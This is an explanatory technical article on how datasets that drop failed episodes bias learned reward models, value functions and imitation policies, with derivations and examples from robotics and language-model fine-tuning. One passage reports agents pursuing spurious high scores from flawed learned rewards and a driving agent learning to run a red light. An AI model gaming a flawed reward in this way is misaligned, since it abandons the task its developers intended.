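# Correcting reward models trained on datasets that leave out failures

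## How failed episodes come to be missing from training data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule, usually probabilistic, for picking actions. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a robot arm trying once to put a mug in a sink or a language model writing out one solution to a mathematics problem. For the language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The record of an episode, which many papers call a trajectory or a rollout, lists its states, actions and rewards in order.

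Much of the field rests on value functions, which give the future reward an agent can expect. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, write the two standard ones for a policy $\pi$ as

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\,\Big|\,S_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\,\Big|\,S_0=s,A_0=a\Big],$$

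where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, treats the common case in which an episode ends in success or failure and the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end. $V$ is then the probability of eventually succeeding from a state, and $Q$ is that probability once the agent has taken a particular action there. If a robot that has just grasped a mug goes on to place it correctly in 8 attempts out of 10, the value of that state is 0.8. The two failures belong in the denominator, and a record without them gives 1.

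In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log and makes no new attempts, so it can learn about failure only from that log. The policy that generated the log is called the behaviour policy. It may be a person with a remote control, an older version of the same model, or a mixture of several policies.

Reinforcement learning also needs rewards. Video games have built-in scores, but tasks such as folding a napkin do not, so developers train a reward model, a learned function that scores a robot's behaviour in place of a human judge or a hand-written rule. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) defines a robot reward model as a function that maps an episode's camera observations and a written instruction to a score at each time step. Developers use these scores as the target of further reinforcement learning and, at deployment,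 to choose among candidate actions.

The simplest reward model is a success classifier, which scores a whole episode as 1 or 0. A progress predictor gives a graded score. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, train theirs to rate the end of an episode from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose this scale after simulations in which policies learned faster from learned progress scores than from a learned binary score. Other progress predictors score each frame. The ReWind model, as Tian and colleagues describe it, learns to output $t/T$ at frame $t$ of a demonstration $T$ frames long, so the score rises steadily to 1. These labels need no annotation, but they are correct only if the demonstration succeeded.

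The remaining kind of reward model learns from pairwise preferences. A person picks the better of two episodes or answers, and the model learns scores $r$ whose difference predicts the choice, usually through $P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Language-model developers use such models where no program can check the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their use in the last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, alongside rewards that a program can verify.

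### Where the failures go

The best-known community collection of robot data, *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), involved 21 institutions and holds more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. Most are demonstrations, in which a competent operator or policy carries out the task. Lee and colleagues call the collection "success-heavy" and gave every episode they drew from it the top score of 5, reasoning that a demonstration is a success. A few of those scores may be too high. When Ji, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBrain*, selected 51,403 episodes from the same collection to train a planning model, one of their rules was to discard videos of failed tasks, which suggests that the collection contains some.

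Failures can also go missing after a dataset is released, as with DROID. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that 50 data collectors marked each episode as a success or not as they recorded it. About 76,000 were successes. The team also released roughly 16,000 that were not, but left them out of the dataset's stated size. Users of the data tend to remove these unsuccessful episodes. *Cloak* (2026), a paper on transferring manipulation skills between robots, reports dropping every episode labeled a failure, which it puts at about 22% of 95,000 (the DROID team's figures imply 17%). *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robots, describes a DROID subset of 74,604 episodes, all marked successful.

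Some failures never reach a dataset. The *LeRobot documentation* for Hugging Face's widely available robot-learning toolkit explains that, while recording, an operator can press the right arrow key to save an episode and move on, or the left arrow key to delete it and retry. If an operator fumbles a grasp and presses the left arrow, the uploaded dataset won't include that attempt.

Training a language model only on its own correct solutions is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the procedure. For a problem $x$, a model generates $K$ candidate solutions $y_1,\dots,y_K$, and a checker compares each final answer with the correct one. The developer keeps the set $\mathcal{Y}^{+}(x)$ of correct solutions for supervised training and discards the rest. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sampling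 several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones, which yielded about 600,000 reasoning samples.

Training data for software agents (language models that run commands and edit files over many steps) is filtered in much the same way. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a strong model attempts software repairs, and a weaker student model is then trained only on the runs that resolved the issue. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) report in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that this discarded about 61% of the runs. In *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks under each of three harnesses (the software that connects a model to the computer it works on), and the developers kept the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test. If each harness ran each task once, they discarded about 74% of 159,000 attempts.

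Some projects do keep failed episodes. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) releases 3,118 attempts by robot policies, labelled by outcome: 724 successes, 106 suboptimal episodes and 2,288 failures. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) sets out rules for keeping unsuccessful runs that show useful diagnosis or recovery, and for rejecting successful runs that relied on leaked answers. In robotics, at least, keeping failures is the exception. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) finds that most existing datasets are strongly biased toward successful expert demonstrations, with failures often discarded or only coarsely labelled.

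### Why curators drop them

Failed episodes are missing partly because they are hard to collect on robots. Tian and colleagues point out that a language model can produce bad text easily and in parallel, whereas every robot failure takes up time on physical hardware and may damage it. Few laboratories want to collect failures in bulk. The dominant training method, imitation learning, also gives them no reason to keep the failures that happen anyway, because a policy that copies every action in its data copies the mistakes too. Ji and colleagues justify their rule on these grounds, saying that unsuccessful demonstrations hinder learning.

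There is evidence that training on failed runs makes an agent worse. Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on 5,000 successful agent runs, and it resolved 30.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. When they added 5,000 unsuccessful runs, the figure fell to 28.5%. Filtering out failures therefore worked better than imitating every run, but it also discarded useful data. When a second language model marked the harmful steps, and the student saw those steps as context without learning to reproduce them, the resolution rate rose to 32.2%. Most steps in the unsuccessful runs were not mistakes. The second model marked only 7.1% of them as harmful, against 4.1% in successful runs. It probably missed many, since it caught only 28% of the harmful steps in hand-labelled runs, but when the researchers read 20 runs themselves,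 they found mistakes in no more than 24% of the steps in unsuccessful ones. Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add in *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work through a command line, that filtering for success can remove the steps from which an agent would learn to diagnose an error and recover.

All of these reasons concern policies. A policy has to reproduce good behaviour, while a reward model has to tell good behaviour from bad, so it needs examples of both. Lee and colleagues say that data dominated by successes suits imitation but is poorly suited to training reward models. The problem arises because the same datasets are used for both. Tian and colleagues blame this reuse for the inflated scores that robot reward models give to poor behaviour. Preference datasets are also filtered, but their filters act on pairs of answers.

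### How much of a failure survives

An analyst's options for dealing with a missing failure depend on which parts of its record remain. For attempt $i$, let $Y_i$ be the outcome, and let $X_i$ be everything else one might record about the attempt, including the instruction, states, and actions. The inclusion indicator $D_i$ equals 1 if the outcome is in the training data and 0 otherwise. The inclusion probability is $P(D_i=1\mid X_i,Y_i)$. Under a strict success filter, it is 1 for successes ($Y_i=1$) and 0 for failures ($Y_i=0$). Looser filters let some failures through.

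Take the 3,118 policy attempts in *Rollout then Recycle* and suppose that a curator damages the data, more severely each time.

In the mildest case, the curator erases only the outcome labels of the 2,288 failures. A user can still watch each video, see which instruction the robot had, and count the episodes with no reward. Film recommendation has the same structure. Wang and colleagues describe users who mostly rate the films they like, and when a rating is missing, the platform still has a record of the user and the film.

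In a worse case, called dropout, the recording stops part-way, for instance because an emergency stop cuts the log at the moment of collision. Wang and colleagues model dropout with an indicator for each time step, $\eta_t$, which is 1 while the recording continues and stays at 0 once it has stopped. Their example is a set of hospital records on sepsis. Patients who died have shorter records and higher organ-failure scores, so the sickest patients contribute the fewest observations. An analyst who ignores this can underestimate a treatment's effect on the score. The data still include the steps before the break and show that the break occurred.

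In the worst case, the curator deletes the failed episodes and keeps no record of them, leaving 830 rollouts. (Filtering on the reward field would leave only 724, because suboptimal episodes have a reward of 0.) A user of the remaining file cannot tell whether the robots made 3,118 attempts or 900. The instructions and starting positions of the deleted attempts are also gone, so the user cannot see which tasks were hard.

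Statisticians have terms for the mildest and the worst of these. A censored sample still lists the excluded cases and lacks only their outcomes: the 3,118 rollouts with 2,288 blanks. A truncated sample has lost the excluded cases altogether: the 830 rollouts on their own. (Machine-learning papers often use "truncation" for cutting an episode short, which here is always dropout.)

Whether a sample is censored or truncated depends as much on what data the analyst can get as on the filter. The DROID subset in *MolmoAct2* is a truncated sample to anyone who has only that subset, but the failures are in the public release and anyone can put them back. Slinko and colleagues likewise found the unsuccessful SWE-smith runs in the published dataset and trained on them. For *Marathoner*, the published counts give only a rough total of failures, and someone with the full task list could work out which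 tasks never produced a passing run, but not what went wrong in them. An episode that an operator deleted with the left arrow key can't be recovered in any of these ways.

### Whether the selection can be ignored

A separate matter is what the selection depends on. It is ignorable (the statistical literature also says "missing at random") if, given the recorded information, inclusion has nothing further to do with the outcome:

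$$P(D=1\mid X,Y)=P(D=1\mid X).$$

Selection is nonignorable, or "missing not at random", if inclusion depends on the missing outcome even after accounting for everything on record. Wang and colleagues use the standard example of a clinical trial, where the loss of a patient is ignorable if they leave because of recorded side effects, but nonignorable if they leave because of an unrecorded decline in health. Ji and colleagues' selection rules include both kinds. They drop videos with a resolution below 128 pixels, which is a recorded property, and videos of failed tasks, which are identified by their outcome.

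One cannot tell from the observed data which kind of missingness is present. Wang and colleagues state that this judgement has to rest on knowledge of the setting. The user of a curated dataset often knows more about this than a medical statistician does, because the curator wrote down the filtering rule, such as keeping a run if it passes all unit tests. The rule is harder to know when operators delete runs by hand, because some delete only failures and others also delete clumsy successes.

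Wang and colleagues note that nonignorable missingness becomes ignorable in the special case where the recorded state and action fully determine the reward, because selecting on the reward is then selecting on recorded information. A language model's wrong answer may be such a case, provided that someone kept the text and that correctness depends on the text alone. Even then, a strict success filter leaves no wrong answers with labels, so a model has no examples from which to learn how wrong answers score.

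Which corrections are possible depends on how much of the record is lost. With a censored sample, an analyst can compare the included and excluded cases, estimate how inclusion depends on $X$, and then reweight the data, impute the missing values, or model inclusion and outcome together. If an episode drops out partway, the same methods apply up to its last recorded step. A truncated sample has no excluded cases to compare, so any correction needs outside information, such as a count of the attempts or an assumption about the shape of the distribution the missing outcomes came from.

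## What success-only data does to learned rewards and values

Suppose that a curator has kept every successful episode and deleted every failed one. Without discounting, the true value of a state is its success rate under the behaviour policy, $V(s)=P(Y=1\mid s)$, but someone who has only the filtered file can estimate only the success rate among kept episodes, which is

$$P(Y=1\mid s,\,D=1)=1$$

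for every state, and likewise for every action. If 1,000 episodes pass through state A and 300 succeed, while 1,000 pass through state B and 900 succeed, the file shows 300 successes out of 300 for A and 900 out of 900 for B. A value function fitted to these episodes is flat. Ten times as much data would give 3,000 out of 3,000 and 9,000 out of 9,000.

A success classifier has the same problem because its training data contains no failures. Its usual loss on a success is $-\log \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of success. This loss approaches zero as $\hat p$ approaches 1, so a classifier that gives 1 to every video, including a video of an empty table, fits the data perfectly. Progress predictors have labels $t/T$ that vary, but only with time. The frame halfway through a kept demonstration gets 0.5 whether the behaviour policy usually succeeded from there or almost never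 did.

Looser filters squeeze the values together without flattening them. If the curator keeps every success and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the failures, the success rate in the file is

$$\frac{V(s)}{V(s)+\varepsilon\,(1-V(s))}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, state A rises from 0.30 to 0.81 and state B from 0.90 to 0.99. B still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.18. When nobody knows how a dataset came to have its mix of outcomes, the direction of the error can be unclear too. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) reports that its value function for robot policies can skew optimistic or pessimistic depending on the makeup of the data, and leaves open how to characterise the bias. With a perfect success filter, the estimates cannot be too low, because every state appears to have a success rate of 1, the highest possible.

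### A fast route and a safe route

Discounting makes the learned values vary again, but in a misleading way. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the undiscounted success probability after action $a$, and let $N$ be the number of further steps before the reward of 1 arrives. The discounted value is then

$$Q_\gamma(s,a)=Q(s,a)\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\mid s,a,Y=1\big].$$

The first factor measures how reliably an action succeeds, and the second measures how fast it succeeds when it does. A filter that removes every failure sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so a value function trained on the remaining episodes ranks actions only by their speed when they succeed.

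Suppose a robot chooses between two routes to a goal, with $\gamma=0.9$. After the choice, the fast route takes 2 steps and succeeds 30% of the time. The safe route takes 5 steps and succeeds 90% of the time.

| Route | True value | Value from successes only |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | $0.3\times0.9^2=0.243$ | $0.9^2=0.81$ |
| Safe | $0.9\times0.9^5=0.531$ | $0.9^5=0.59$ |

The safe route is worth more than twice as much as the fast one, but the success-only values rank the fast one higher. The filter inflates each value by a factor of $1/Q(s,a)$, which is 1.1 for the safe route and 3.3 for the fast one, so it inflates the values of the least reliable actions most. The fast route would have to succeed at least 66% of the time to be worth as much as the safe one, but on success-only data it would score 0.81 even if it succeeded once in a hundred attempts.

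Letting a few failures through may not be enough to restore the ranking. If the curator keeps 10% of failures, the estimates become 0.66 for the fast route and 0.58 for the safe one, which is still the wrong way round. They change places only when about 17% of failures survive. (A policy trained by imitating the kept episodes is better off here, because three quarters of them take the safe route if the robot tried both equally often.)

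### How the filter changes the dynamics

Many algorithms learn values from single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and not from whole episodes. One might hope that a filter on the final outcome would leave the individual transitions alone. It does not, and Bayes' rule gives the exact change:

$$P(s'\mid s,a,Y=1)=\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,a,s')\;P(s'\mid s,a)}{P(Y=1\mid s,a)}.$$

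Assume that the state records everything relevant to the future (the Markov property). Once the agent has reached $s'$, its chance of success no longer depends on how it got there, so the first factor in the numerator is $V(s')$. The denominator is $Q(s,a)$. Therefore

$$P(s'\mid s,a,\text{success})=P(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{V(s')}{Q(s,a)},$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the undiscounted values of the behaviour policy. If an action sometimes leads somewhere good and sometimes somewhere bad, the good results are over-represented in the file and the bad ones under-represented, in proportion to $V(s')$. The data keep the lucky draws.

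For example, suppose closing a gripper on a mug gives a firm grip half the time and a loose grip half the time, and the robot then succeeds in 80% of cases from a firm grip and 20% from a loose one. Then $Q=0.5$, and the grip is firm in the kept episodes with probability $0.5\times0.8/0.5=0.8$. A dynamics model trained on these episodes would overestimate how often closing the gripper gives a firm grip. If the mug sometimes shattered, so that $V(s')=0$, none of the kept episodes would include shattering.

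The error would remain even if the learner knew the true value of each next state. Averaging the correct values, 0.8 and 0.2, over the kept transitions gives $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ instead of 0.5. In general the excess is $\mathrm{Var}(V(s')\mid s,a)/Q(s,a)$, so the filter inflates the estimate most at steps where the next state's value depends heavily on chance.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits the return of an episode into the average return from its starting state, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of random transitions (luck). The luck in one transition is $V(s')-\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$. It averages zero over all episodes but 0.18 over the successful attempts to grasp the mug, which is exactly the error above.

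The filter also reweights the starting states by $V(s_0)/P(Y=1)$, so easy starts are overrepresented and the task looks easier than it is. If half the mugs start upright, and the robot succeeds with 90% of those but only 30% of the mugs lying on their side, then 75% of the kept episodes begin with an upright mug.

The same change in the dynamics appears in theory that treats control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, conditions on the agent behaving optimally and points out that this alters the starting states and transitions as well as the actions. The resulting agent acts as if it could partly control its environment and prevent the unlikely but very bad outcomes of risky actions, so it seeks risk. Levine weights each episode by an exponential of its reward, whereas success conditioning, as Russo notes, keeps or drops each episode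 outright. Levine's remedy is to keep the true dynamics fixed and let only the policy change, but someone who has only success-filtered data lacks an unbiased sample of those dynamics.

Experiments on hindsight experience replay, a technique for training agents to reach many different goals, show how much this harms behaviour. When a robot aims for one place and ends up in another, the algorithm relabels the attempt as a success at reaching the second place. Most of the training examples are therefore successes at reaching some goal. In *USHER*, Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022) call the effect survivorship bias and prove the tilted-dynamics formula for it, with "reached this goal" in place of "succeeded".

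In their simplest test, which closely resembles the two routes, a short path to the goal crosses a square with a 75% chance of stopping the robot, and a longer path avoids that square. Ordinary Q-learning settled on the long path, while the agent trained with hindsight replay took the short one and reached the goal less often. In a simulated driving task, the agent trained with hindsight replay learned to run a red light. When the task was to throw a ball that wind blew off course half the time, hindsight replay succeeded 55% of the time, and a version that corrected the bias succeeded 75% of the time. On a physical robot, hindsight replay reached 4 of 10 goals and the corrected version reached 6 of 10, but these are too few attempts to be conclusive.

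Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, construct a more extreme case. They add an action that moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there permanently. Hindsight replay treats wherever the agent lands as a goal the action reached, and they prove that it therefore overestimates the action's value for every state and every goal. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose this action every time. Hindsight replay at least keeps a record of every attempt and its original goal, unlike a success-filtered dataset.

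### Luck in return-conditioned policies

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) finds the same fault in return-conditioned policies, a popular family that includes the Decision Transformer. Such a policy trains on all the episodes in a log and learns to predict the action from the current state and the total reward that followed. At deployment, the user asks for a high total reward, and the policy takes the actions that usually preceded one. Although the training data includes the failures, this request makes the policy imitate only the successful episodes.

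In their gambling example, a random policy picks one of three actions equally often. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the episodes that paid exactly 1, two thirds took the sure action and one third took this gamble. (The proportions imply that the gamble pays 1 about half the time.) A policy asked for a reward of 1 copies that mixture, and its average reward is

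$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)=-0.17,$$

even though an action that guarantees 1 is available. A value function fitted to the same episodes would do no better at telling the two actions apart, since it would assign 1 to both.

Paster and colleagues attribute the failure to "unrealistic environment dynamics". When the unsuccessful attempts are hidden, the gambler always wins in the remaining data. More data does not help, because the one-third share comes from the true probabilities, not from sampling noise. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, increasing the training data from 5% to all 5 million frames did not improve their return-conditioned policy. In the gambling task, their return-conditioned policy averaged −0.02, while Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns values from the complete log, scored the maximum of 1.

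*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a wider gap. One action has a 1% chance of earning a reward of 100, and another always earns 10. A policy asked for 100 takes the first action and earns 1 on average. The request would make sense only if the policy could also choose the 1% transition, but it controls only its own actions.

Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, a policy trained this way reliably achieves a requested outcome if and only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. In the tilted-dynamics formula, this means $V(s')/Q(s,a)$ must equal 1 for every next state that can occur.

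### When actions have fixed consequences

That condition holds automatically in a deterministic environment. If an action can lead to only one next state, then $V(s')=Q(s,a)$ and the filter has no lucky transitions to select. A language model writing a solution generates text in a deterministic environment, because its next state is the text so far plus the token it generates.

The learned values are still wrong as estimates for the behaviour policy. A half-finished solution that the model would complete correctly 30% of the time still gets a value of 1, because the filter kept only the completions in which the model later made good choices. In a deterministic environment, however, 1 is the correct undiscounted value for a policy that always chooses well, because some sequence of actions succeeds from every state on a successful episode, and that sequence will work again. In the gambling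 task, it might not. Blier and Ollivier prove a related result, that hindsight replay is unbiased in deterministic environments where every goal can be reached from every starting state.

Whether a task counts as deterministic depends on what the data record. If a robot's cameras cannot show how slippery a mug is, the same recorded state and action will sometimes end in a firm grip and sometimes in a dropped mug. The outcome is therefore random given the recorded data, and keeping only the successes selects for less slippery mugs.

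In a deterministic environment, the remaining problem is that the data doesn't cover actions that fail. Suppose a robot can grasp a mug by the handle, the rim or the base, and only the handle works. The kept episodes all show handle grasps, correctly labeled 1. A reward model fits this data equally well whether it gives the other two grasps 0 or 1. The model has to extrapolate to these unseen failures, and how it does so depends on its architecture and earlier training.

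*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. Suppose each context $x$ in the training data appears with only one action, $a=\pi(x)$. Then for any predictor $f(x,a)$ of the outcome, the predictor $h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$ ignores the action and has exactly the same training loss. This is true even if the data include failures. The proof shows only that a network could fit the data while ignoring actions. A trained network may still learn something about other actions from similar contexts.

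Their experiments suggest that networks often learn little about failure from successes alone. The team worked with world models, which predict how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions, usually as video. They adapted one to their own robot arm using only successful demonstrations, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed when the arm carried them out. In 65 cases, the predicted ending was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. That measure is somewhat harsh, since on a separate set of 15 failing sequences it counted 13 predictions as successes, while a majority of human raters counted 8. A model fine-tuned on 31 successful demonstrations gave success-like predictions for all 15 failures, and still did after the team added 24 successful runs with altered actions. Adding 90 failed runs as well reduced the number to 6.

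The kind of failure may matter too. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures from a policy's own attempts with 140 they made by altering successful demonstrations partway through. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the predicted values of successful and failing actions was only 0.014 with the first set and 0.124 with the second. This would be expected if the model needs to see different actions in the same situation, but the test failures were also altered demonstrations, which favours the second set.

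*MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, includes a possible example of such an extrapolation. When the video model Wan2.2 was given an instruction describing a robot that tries and fails to lift a milk carton, it produced a clean, physically plausible lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to a "success prior" learned from mostly successful examples, though a single video cannot establish the cause.

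*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), however, describes a world model, Prophet, that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target or drifting away after contact. The evidence consists of examples, not a failure-by-failure count, and Prophet may have learned how grasps go wrong before fine-tuning. Still, the result is plausible because a model that has learned from successes how arms and objects move can apply the same physics to a bad action, provided the filter has not distorted the transitions. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) likewise attributes false predictions mainly to poor coverage. It finds them concentrated in states and actions that are rare in the training data, and reports adapting a model to new environments with as few as 50 well-chosen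 episodes.

### Overestimation with other causes

Offline reinforcement learning had a well-known overestimation problem long before anyone worried about success filters, and the two are easy to confuse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains the older problem through the target that Q-learning trains towards:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum runs over all actions, including ones that nobody took in state $s'$. The network's estimates for those actions contain errors, and the maximum tends to pick an action whose error is large and positive. The update then copies that error into the value of the previous state, a process called bootstrapping, and further updates carry it back through the episode. An offline agent can't discover the error by trying the overrated action, as an agent that could act would.

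The standard remedy is pessimism, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as subtracting a penalty that is large where data are sparse, so that the agent prefers actions with both high estimated values and good support in the data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) trains two Q-networks and measures uncertainty by the difference between their estimates. Its lower bound is the average of the two estimates minus a multiple of half that difference.

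Pessimism does not correct the robot's choice between the two routes. Both are common in the kept data, so two networks trained on enough of it would both estimate the fast route's value at 0.81. The penalty for disagreement between them would be close to zero, and the robot would still take the fast route. Taking the maximum does not cause the error either, because a plain average over the kept episodes also gives 0.81. Conservative Q-learning is a pessimistic method and solved the gambling task, but its training data included the lost bets.

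Pessimism is more useful against missing coverage. A pessimistic model would give low scores to grasping the mug by the rim or base because the dataset contains no such grasps. It would also give a low score to an unfamiliar grasp that works. Xu and colleagues show that low scores can be poor evidence of failure. On one set of simulated tasks, their models gave values above 0.5 to only 2.5% of failing action sequences, but they also gave values of 0.5 or less to about 99% of the successful ones.

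A third kind of error arises when preference data cluster in high-reward regions. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied it in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using small simulated environments and preferences generated by a program. They trained a reward model alongside an agent, the sampler, and took the pairs of episode segments for comparison from the sampler's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The sampler performed better with more training, but the new agent trained on the resulting reward model performed worse.

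The preference data may explain this. With 8 million steps, the sampler performed well for most of the time it was producing segments, so nearly all the comparisons were between two good segments. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new agent, which begins by flailing. They found no significant effect of the sampler's training in their other, much simpler environment, where the agent has to stay inside one of two rooms.

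In that simpler environment, the learned rewards did go wrong in regions the data barely covered. The sampler spent most of its time in the correct room, and single reward networks sometimes gave high scores to places outside it. Some new agents pursued those scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks solved the problem because their errors outside the room differed and partly cancelled out.

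These experiments did not filter out failures, and each preference was an unbiased draw given the two segments, so the problem was which segments the labeller saw. Averaging several networks works when they disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, but five networks trained on the kept episodes from the two routes would all give the fast route 0.81, so their average would also be 0.81.

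## When leaving out failures does little harm to the policy

Values estimated only from successes are higher for the fast route than for the safe one, yet imitating the same episodes improves the robot's choices. If the robot tried both routes equally often, it succeeded 60% of the time overall, and three quarters of its successes took the safe route. A policy that imitates these successes therefore takes the safe route three quarters of the time and succeeds with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.3=0.75$.

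Russo proves that this holds in general. Let $\pi_0$ be the behaviour policy and $\pi_+$ the policy that imitates the actions in its successful episodes. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=P(a\mid s,\text{success})=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where $Q$ and $V$ are the undiscounted success probabilities under $\pi_0$. Actions that succeed more often than average in a state become more common there, and the others become rarer. From every state, $\pi_+$ therefore succeeds at least as often as $\pi_0$.

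The guarantee assumes unlimited data, exact imitation and correct success labels. If several policies generated the data, as with robot data from many operators, the guarantee may also require the state to include the episode's history.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, give another reason to think failures are dispensable. The basic one, REINFORCE, weights each episode by its reward, so an episode with a reward of 0 has no weight. Russo shows that the first gradient step of imitating successes points in exactly the same direction as a REINFORCE step. Later steps on the same data differ, because by then the policy has moved away from the one that generated the episodes. (Practical versions usually subtract a baseline from the reward. Failures then do contribute, mainly by reducing noise.)

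### How much the policy improves

The size of the gain depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures this with the action-influence of a state, the squared ratio of the standard deviation of $Q$ to its mean when $\pi_0$ picks the action:

$$\mathcal{I}(s)=\left(\frac{\mathrm{Stdev}_{a\sim\pi_0}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)}\right)^2.$$

He proves that three quantities are exactly equal at every state:

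$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_+}[Q(s,a)]-V(s)}{V(s)}\;=\;\chi^2(\pi_+\|\pi_0)\;=\;\mathcal{I}(s),\qquad \chi^2(\pi_+\|\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi_+(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s))^2}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

The left side is the relative gain from using $\pi_+$ for one step and $\pi_0$ afterwards. Using $\pi_+$ throughout gains at least as much. The middle term measures how far the policy moved. For the two routes, the mean success rate is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the action-influence is $(0.3/0.6)^2=0.25$. The relative gain is $0.15/0.6=0.25$, and the $\chi^2$ term is $0.25^2/0.5+0.25^2/0.5=0.25$.

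Imitating successes barely improves the policy when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, a gambler pulls one of two arms once. The first arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time. Among the successes, 49.5% came from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so $\pi_+$ pulls the arms in those proportions. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the distance to the best policy, and the action-influence is 0.0001. With enough data on both arms, including their failures, a learner could identify the second arm as better and always pull it.

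Russo also identifies the optimisation problem that $\pi_+$ solves. With $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ for the advantage of an action, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_s d(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s d^{+}(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\sum_s d^{+}(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to a state under $\pi_0$, and $d^{+}(s)$ is the expected number in successful episodes. $\pi_+$ takes the most advantageous actions it can while staying close to $\pi_0$. Common algorithms such as PPO also limit how far a policy moves, but their users choose the limit, whereas here the action-influence determines it. The $\chi^2$ limit restricts rare actions especially tightly. For example, if $\pi_0$ succeeds 10% of the time and takes an action that always leads to success once in a thousand attempts, $\pi_+$ takes that action once in a hundred.

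Because the three quantities are equal, a developer can estimate the gain without running the new policy, by measuring how far it has moved from the old policy at states in held-out successful episodes. Language-model developers can do this because they have both models. With human demonstrations, the developer has no $\pi_0$ to query, and a success-filtered file contains only actions drawn from $\pi_+$.

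### Imitation cannot copy luck

If luck contributed to the successful episodes, $\pi_+$ will visit different states from the ones in those episodes. When the robot closed its gripper on a mug, it got a firm grip half the time, but 80% of the successful episodes had a firm grip. $\pi_+$ closes the gripper in the same way, so it also gets a loose grip half the time. It most needs examples of what to do then, but only 20% of the episodes it imitates include a loose grip.

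Russo shows that the success rates of the trained policy $\hat\pi$ and $\pi_+$ differ by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$. Here $\Delta$ is the excess imitation loss of $\hat\pi$ compared with $\pi_+$, and $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of visits by $\pi_+$ to visits in the successful episodes. (The printed proposition inverts this ratio, but its proof uses it this way.) For the loose grip the ratio is $0.5/0.2=2.5$. In a deterministic environment such as text generation, $M=1$, so the bound has no extra factor for the change from training to deployment. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore has a better theoretical basis than imitating successful robot episodes.

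### When "success" is a proxy

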